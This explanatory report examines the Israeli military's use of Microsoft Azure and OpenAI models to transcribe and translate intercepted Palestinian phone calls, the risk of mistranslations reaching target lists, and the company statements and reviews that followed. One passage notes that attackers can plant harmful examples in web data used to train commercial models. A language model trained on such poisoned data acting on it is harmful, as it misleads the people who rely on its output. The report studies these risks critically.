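The fear is understandable, because a reviewer who rejects a correct flag may have let a militant go, and colleagues may later find out, while one who approves a wrong flag may never learn of the mistake. That pressure would especially affect the analysts under 20 whom AP's intelligence officer worried about. But Mimran and the officer were both giving their judgement, and neither said how many errors reviewers had missed.

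EchoNova checks how consistently its human transcribers work by giving them all some of the same test clips and hiding duplicates in their queues. The Israeli military could similarly slip known mistranslations into its reviewers' files and count how many they catch, but it has not published such a figure.

Review also can't catch calls that the software wrongly passes over. If a speech recogniser transcribes a real threat as small talk, a search for threats won't find the call, so no reviewer will open it.

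### Commercial models and the process they replaced

Four months before AP's report, Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024) argued in *Mind the Gap* that militaries may need to keep their AI separate from commercial foundation models, the general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. They gave several reasons. The models are inaccurate, especially on material unlike their training data. That training data includes civilians' personal information, which developers can't reliably remove and which could be used for surveillance and target lists. Attackers can plant harmful examples in the web pages that developers collect for training. Nobody can fully trace the data and labour that went into a commercial model, although military systems normally require such a record.

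The first reason fits the Arabic results well, since tools that do well on standard Arabic do much worse on Palestinian Arabic. But it isn't an argument against commercial models in particular. Khlaaf and colleagues write that models built only for the military would not fix the inaccuracy, and that Lavender and Gospel, their main examples of deadly error, are not foundation models. The point about personal information matters little for translation, where the sensitive material comes from the intercepted call and not from the model's training. The objections about security and traceability do distinguish a bought model from one the military builds itself, though in-house developers can also start from a public model and inherit its problems.

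The best argument for the tools is that the human linguists whose work they took over also mishear dialect, get tired and miss code words, and no army has enough linguists to listen to every call. If software only picks out calls for a linguist to hear in full, a false alarm wastes a few minutes of the linguist's time, and the army may find a real threat it would otherwise have missed. On this view, a 30% word error rate is hard to judge without giving linguists and software the same calls and counting the serious mistakes each makes, and no such comparison is public.

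This argument is strong where software sorts calls for people who then listen to them, but weaker where it replaces linguists, and Unit 8200 had cut its Arabic specialists before the war. Even if software made fewer mistakes per call than a linguist, it could still bring more innocent people under suspicion because it processes many more calls, including some that nobody would otherwise have heard and that therefore couldn't have put anyone on a target list.

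## How did the Israeli military, Microsoft and OpenAI respond, and what did later reviews find?

The Israeli military defended its AI tools as accurate and well supervised, but would not discuss the commercial ones. OpenAI said it had no partnership with the military. Microsoft at first declined to comment. In May 2025 it said it had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to target or harm people in Gaza. In September it cut off some services to one unit over mass surveillance. Microsoft has not reported testing any translations or tracing any intelligence to a strike in either of its two reviews.

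### The military's defence

The military told the Associated Press that AI tools make intelligence work "more accurate and more effective", produce more targets faster without losing accuracy, and have often helped it minimise civilian casualties. It said analysts use the tools to help identify targets, then examine those targets independently with high-ranking officers and weigh the military advantage against the harm to civilians. Officials also said that several layers of people take part whenever AI plays a role.

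AP reported no figures from the military to support this, such as the share of suggested targets that officers reject. Several layers of review also do little to catch a translation error if every officer reads the same incorrect Hebrew translation.

The military declined to answer AP's detailed questions about American companies' products, and neither confirmed nor denied the intelligence officer's account of Azure. In August 2024, responding to an investigation by +972 Magazine and Local Call, it had said that classified information stays on its own segregated networks. The investigation found that this was not true of at least some intelligence. Responsible Statecraft's republished version, *IDF using Amazon cloud to store intel on 'everyone' in Gaza*, reports that the Military Intelligence Directorate kept one of its surveillance systems on Amazon's public cloud. Three people who took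 part in attacks said the system had supplied "supplementary information" before some airstrikes, though defence sources called its operational role negligible compared with that of the military's internal systems.

The same article describes Microsoft's "disconnected containers", versions of its Azure tools, including transcription and translation, that run on a customer's own servers without an internet connection. These could make the military's position easier to defend, because a unit could translate intercepted calls with Microsoft's software without sending the calls to Microsoft. No source has shown that Unit 8200 did so, but about a third of the military's purchases were for isolated systems.

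### OpenAI and the sales through Azure

In a one-sentence statement in January 2025, OpenAI told +972 Magazine that it "does not have a partnership with the IDF", and it told AP much the same a month later. It did not respond to the magazine's questions about what it knew of the army's use of its products.

OpenAI's statement could be true even if the military used GPT-4 heavily, because the military bought access through Azure and did not need a contract with OpenAI. The statement concerns only who the contract was with, not whether the military used OpenAI's models or what for.

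OpenAI had also changed its usage policies. Until 10 January 2024, they banned activity with a high risk of physical harm, and listed "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples, as The Intercept (2024) first reported. The new version dropped "military and warfare". A spokesperson said in Engadget's *OpenAI's policy no longer explicitly bans the use of its technology* (2024) that the policy still barred customers from using the tools to harm people, develop weapons, destroy property or carry out "communications surveillance", but that some national security uses fitted the company's mission. The spokesperson gave the example of cybersecurity work with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

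The Decoder's *OpenAI no longer explicitly excludes the use of its AI systems* adds that OpenAI's spokesperson, Niko Felix, said the remaining rules applied to militaries too, but would not say whether the ban on harming others generally ruled out military use.

The Israeli army began buying GPT-4 in August 2023, about five months before OpenAI deleted the prohibition on "military and warfare" from its public usage policy. It is unclear whether the prohibition applied to those purchases. In its statements about Israel, Microsoft cites only its own terms as binding on the ministry. If OpenAI's policy did not apply to Azure customers, the deletion changed nothing for the Israeli military, though it made it easier for OpenAI to seek military customers of its own.

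The ban on communications surveillance is closer to what the officer described to AP, because searching a population's intercepted calls for suspicious phrases looks like surveillance in the ordinary sense. But AP could not determine which OpenAI models the military used or what material it used them on, and OpenAI has not announced an investigation like Microsoft's.

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) prohibit customers from automating high-stakes national security decisions without human review. The military could say that it already complies, since people approve its strikes. But the rule does not clearly prohibit an analyst from signing off after only skimming a mistranslated transcript.

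OpenAI does not appear to have said anything more about the Israeli military since AP's report, but it has moved further into military work elsewhere. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, revealed through a freedom of information lawsuit that the US military wanted a tool from the company with "minimal refusal rates". This finding concerns a direct American contract and is not evidence about Israel.

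### Microsoft's first review

On 15 May 2025, three months after declining to comment to AP, Microsoft confirmed in an unsigned blog post that it provided the defence ministry with software, professional services, Azure cloud services and Azure AI services, "including language translation". It said it had also given the Israeli government limited emergency support after 7 October to help rescue hostages, approving some requests and denying others.

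This confirmed AP's report that Microsoft sold translation services to the military, but not that the military used them on intercepted calls.

Microsoft said that it had carried out an internal review and hired an external firm for further fact-finding. The reviewers interviewed dozens of employees and assessed documents. They found "no evidence to date" that anyone had used Azure or Microsoft's AI to target or harm people in Gaza, and no evidence that Israel's defense ministry had broken Microsoft's terms.

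Microsoft did not explain what it counted as "used to target." If the phrase covers only software that picks a person or building to bomb, Microsoft could be right even if everything AP's officer said is true. But if it also covers translating the call that leads an analyst to that person, the officer was describing the use that Microsoft said it had not found.

Microsoft also acknowledged that it cannot see how customers use its software on their own servers, or what the ministry does on other providers' clouds, and that its reviews did not cover either. The reviews therefore would not have covered the disconnected translation tools, or any later step in which an analyst copied a translation from Azure into Lavender or another of the military's own systems.

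Emelia Probasco, a senior fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, responded to Microsoft's statement by saying she was struck that a company was setting terms of use for a government at war. She compared it to a tank manufacturer telling a country what it may use the tanks for (Biesecker, Burke and Mednick, 2025, *Microsoft says it provided AI to Israeli military for war*). Cindy Cohn, executive director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, welcomed "a little bit of transparency" but said many questions remained, including how the military used Microsoft's models on its own servers.

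No Azure for Apartheid, a group of current and former Microsoft employees, called on the company to publish the full report. Hossam Nasr, a member Microsoft had fired in October 2024 for helping organise a vigil for Palestinians at its headquarters, called the statement a "PR stunt". Microsoft had not named the external firm or told Biesecker and colleagues whether the reviewers had consulted the Israeli military, and outsiders can't judge how thorough the review was without the full report.

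### The stored phone calls

On 6 August 2025, The Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200 had been using Azure since 2022 to store recordings of millions of Palestinian phone calls a day. The Guardian's *‘A million calls an hour’* draws on leaked Microsoft documents and interviews with 11 people from the company and Israeli military intelligence. By July 2025, Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio, though some of the data may have belonged to other units.

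The unit typically kept calls for about a month, so officers could listen to earlier calls by someone who had only just come to their attention. Previously, they had to choose people in advance. Sources in Unit 8200 said they had used the archive to research and identify bombing targets in Gaza. One said that before a strike on a person in a crowded area, officers would examine calls made by people nearby. Several sources also said the system had prevented deadly attacks on Israelis.

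This is a more direct link between Azure and airstrikes than AP found, and it comes from several people instead of one. But the link is through stored recordings, and an officer who plays back a call in Arabic is not relying on a machine translation. That officer may even be doing the extra check that AP's officer feared his colleagues would skip. The Guardian's sources did not describe a strike that went wrong because of a transcription or translation error.

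Microsoft told the newspaper that it had "no information" about the kind of data the unit stored. The leaked files suggest that some Microsoft engineers understood the data to include raw intelligence and audio. A senior Microsoft source said the company had told Israeli defence officials not to use its systems to identify targets for lethal strikes.

After publication, the military issued a new statement denying that Microsoft was working with it, or ever had, "on the storage or processing of data". This is very hard to reconcile with Microsoft's statement three months earlier that it supplied the ministry with cloud and translation services. The denial might be true in the narrow sense that Microsoft rented out the equipment and soldiers stored and processed the data themselves.

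Nine days later, Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling to review the allegations, with technical help from a consulting firm. On 25 September it disabled specific cloud storage and AI services for one unit. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had done so because the evidence supported "elements of The Guardian's reporting", including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Smith did not name the unit, but *Israel/OPT* (Davies and Abraham, 2025) reported that Microsoft had told Israeli officials that Unit 8200 had violated its terms of service.

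The effect on the surveillance may have been small. According to The Guardian's sources, the unit planned to move the data to Amazon's cloud (The Decoder, *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation*, 2026).

### What the reviews could establish

Smith wrote that Microsoft never accessed the ministry's content, because it protects the privacy of its customers' data and does not open that data in this type of investigation. The Covington review relied on the company's own records, such as financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages.

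Hospitals, banks and other governments also keep confidential material on Azure, and they would have good cause to worry if Microsoft started reading a customer's files because of a newspaper report alone. But Microsoft's rule against this protects the customer, and the Palestinians whose calls were in the archive also had privacy interests and had never agreed to Microsoft's terms.

Business records were enough to address the surveillance question, because a bill for thousands of terabytes supports a claim of mass storage even if nobody opens a file. They can't reveal translation errors, because a bill for translating a million words looks the same whether the Hebrew is right or wrong. Checking the translations would require the calls themselves, and tracing a strike to a mistranslation would also require the military's targeting files. Microsoft's finding of "no evidence" is therefore very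 weak evidence on whether mistranslations put people on target lists.

Interviews are also unreliable if employees withhold information. *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* (2026), a commentary from the Institute for Human Rights and Business, argues that the first review cleared Microsoft partly because "those who knew most told the least". *Microsoft to tighten human rights measures after inquiry* (Davies and Abraham, 2026) lends this some support. It reports that senior people at Microsoft were concerned that some staff in Israel had not been fully open with headquarters about Unit 8200, and that the inquiry examined whether employees in Tel Aviv had felt torn between the company and the military. Microsoft has not publicly said that anyone misled its reviewers, so the institute's explanation is plausible but unproven.

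*Israel/Palestine* (Human Rights Watch, 2025) describes a letter in which Human Rights Watch and five other rights groups called the September decision a positive step, but urged Microsoft to re-examine all its contracts with the Israeli military and government. They argued that companies doing business in a conflict have to look harder for abuses and should end any relationship that contributes to them. *Data protection complaint filed against Microsoft in Ireland* (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre) reports that the Irish Council for Civil Liberties complained to Ireland's data protection regulator about the stored calls. A regulator could in principle demand information that Microsoft chose not to look at, though deleted or relocated recordings would be harder to examine.

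Emaan Haseem, an engineer whom Google fired after a protest, told AP about a related problem with cloud systems that even their provider can't look into. Haseem had helped test one, and came to see it as a way of building something "where we won't have to care about how our clients are using it". On this view, a company that chooses to build a system it can't look into can't then reassure people by saying it doesn't know how clients use it.

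Microsoft's terms require customers to keep people in charge of how they use AI, so the company could have asked the ministry, without opening any files, how it checks translations, how often reviewers listen to the audio and how many errors they find. Microsoft gave the ministry a chance to show that its use of the disabled services complied with the terms, but has not reported asking about accuracy.

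### What changed and what Microsoft still sells

Microsoft closed the review on 4 June 2026. In Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, the company said that Covington's factual findings had not changed since September, and announced five measures:

- stricter human rights checks before it signs national security contracts
- a review of how it oversees employees' security clearances in some countries outside the United States
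- periodic reviews of its acceptable use policies and how it applies them as circumstances change
- more guidance for employees on those policies
- more ways for employees to raise concerns, including anonymously

These measures could help Microsoft notice another surveillance project earlier, especially if staff with foreign clearances know what they may tell headquarters. None of them addresses the accuracy of Microsoft's translation or transcription. Microsoft also did not repeat its May 2025 statement that it had found no evidence of harm. Covington was investigating surveillance, so the omission isn't a retraction, but the company's broadest reassurance is still based on the earlier, unpublished review.

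Alon Haimovich, the head of Microsoft Israel, stepped down after an investigation by the company's global leadership, and several managers in the subsidiary's governance division reportedly left too. The summary does not cover these departures. In December 2025, shareholders had rejected a proposal for Microsoft to assess how well its human rights checks worked, according to The National.

The employees' campaign continued throughout. Protesters occupied Smith's office in August 2025, and The New Arab's *Microsoft cuts Israeli access to products over Gaza surveillance* (2025) reports that a dozen employees were fired or arrested after protests. ynet's *הצטרפו לאינתיפאדת עובדים. מיקרוסופט מזינה רצח עם בפלסטין* (2026) reports that a Microsoft technician in Italy later resigned over the company's support for Unit 8200 and urged colleagues to use their power.

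They had not won the complete break they wanted. In June 2026, Microsoft still said it provided the defence ministry with software, professional services, Azure cloud services and AI services, including translation. It also continues to work with Israel on cybersecurity. The ministry reportedly wants a smaller contract when it renews at the end of 2026, having moved much of its cloud computing to Amazon and Google. Microsoft has not said which units still use its translation service, or whether the AI services it disabled included translation.
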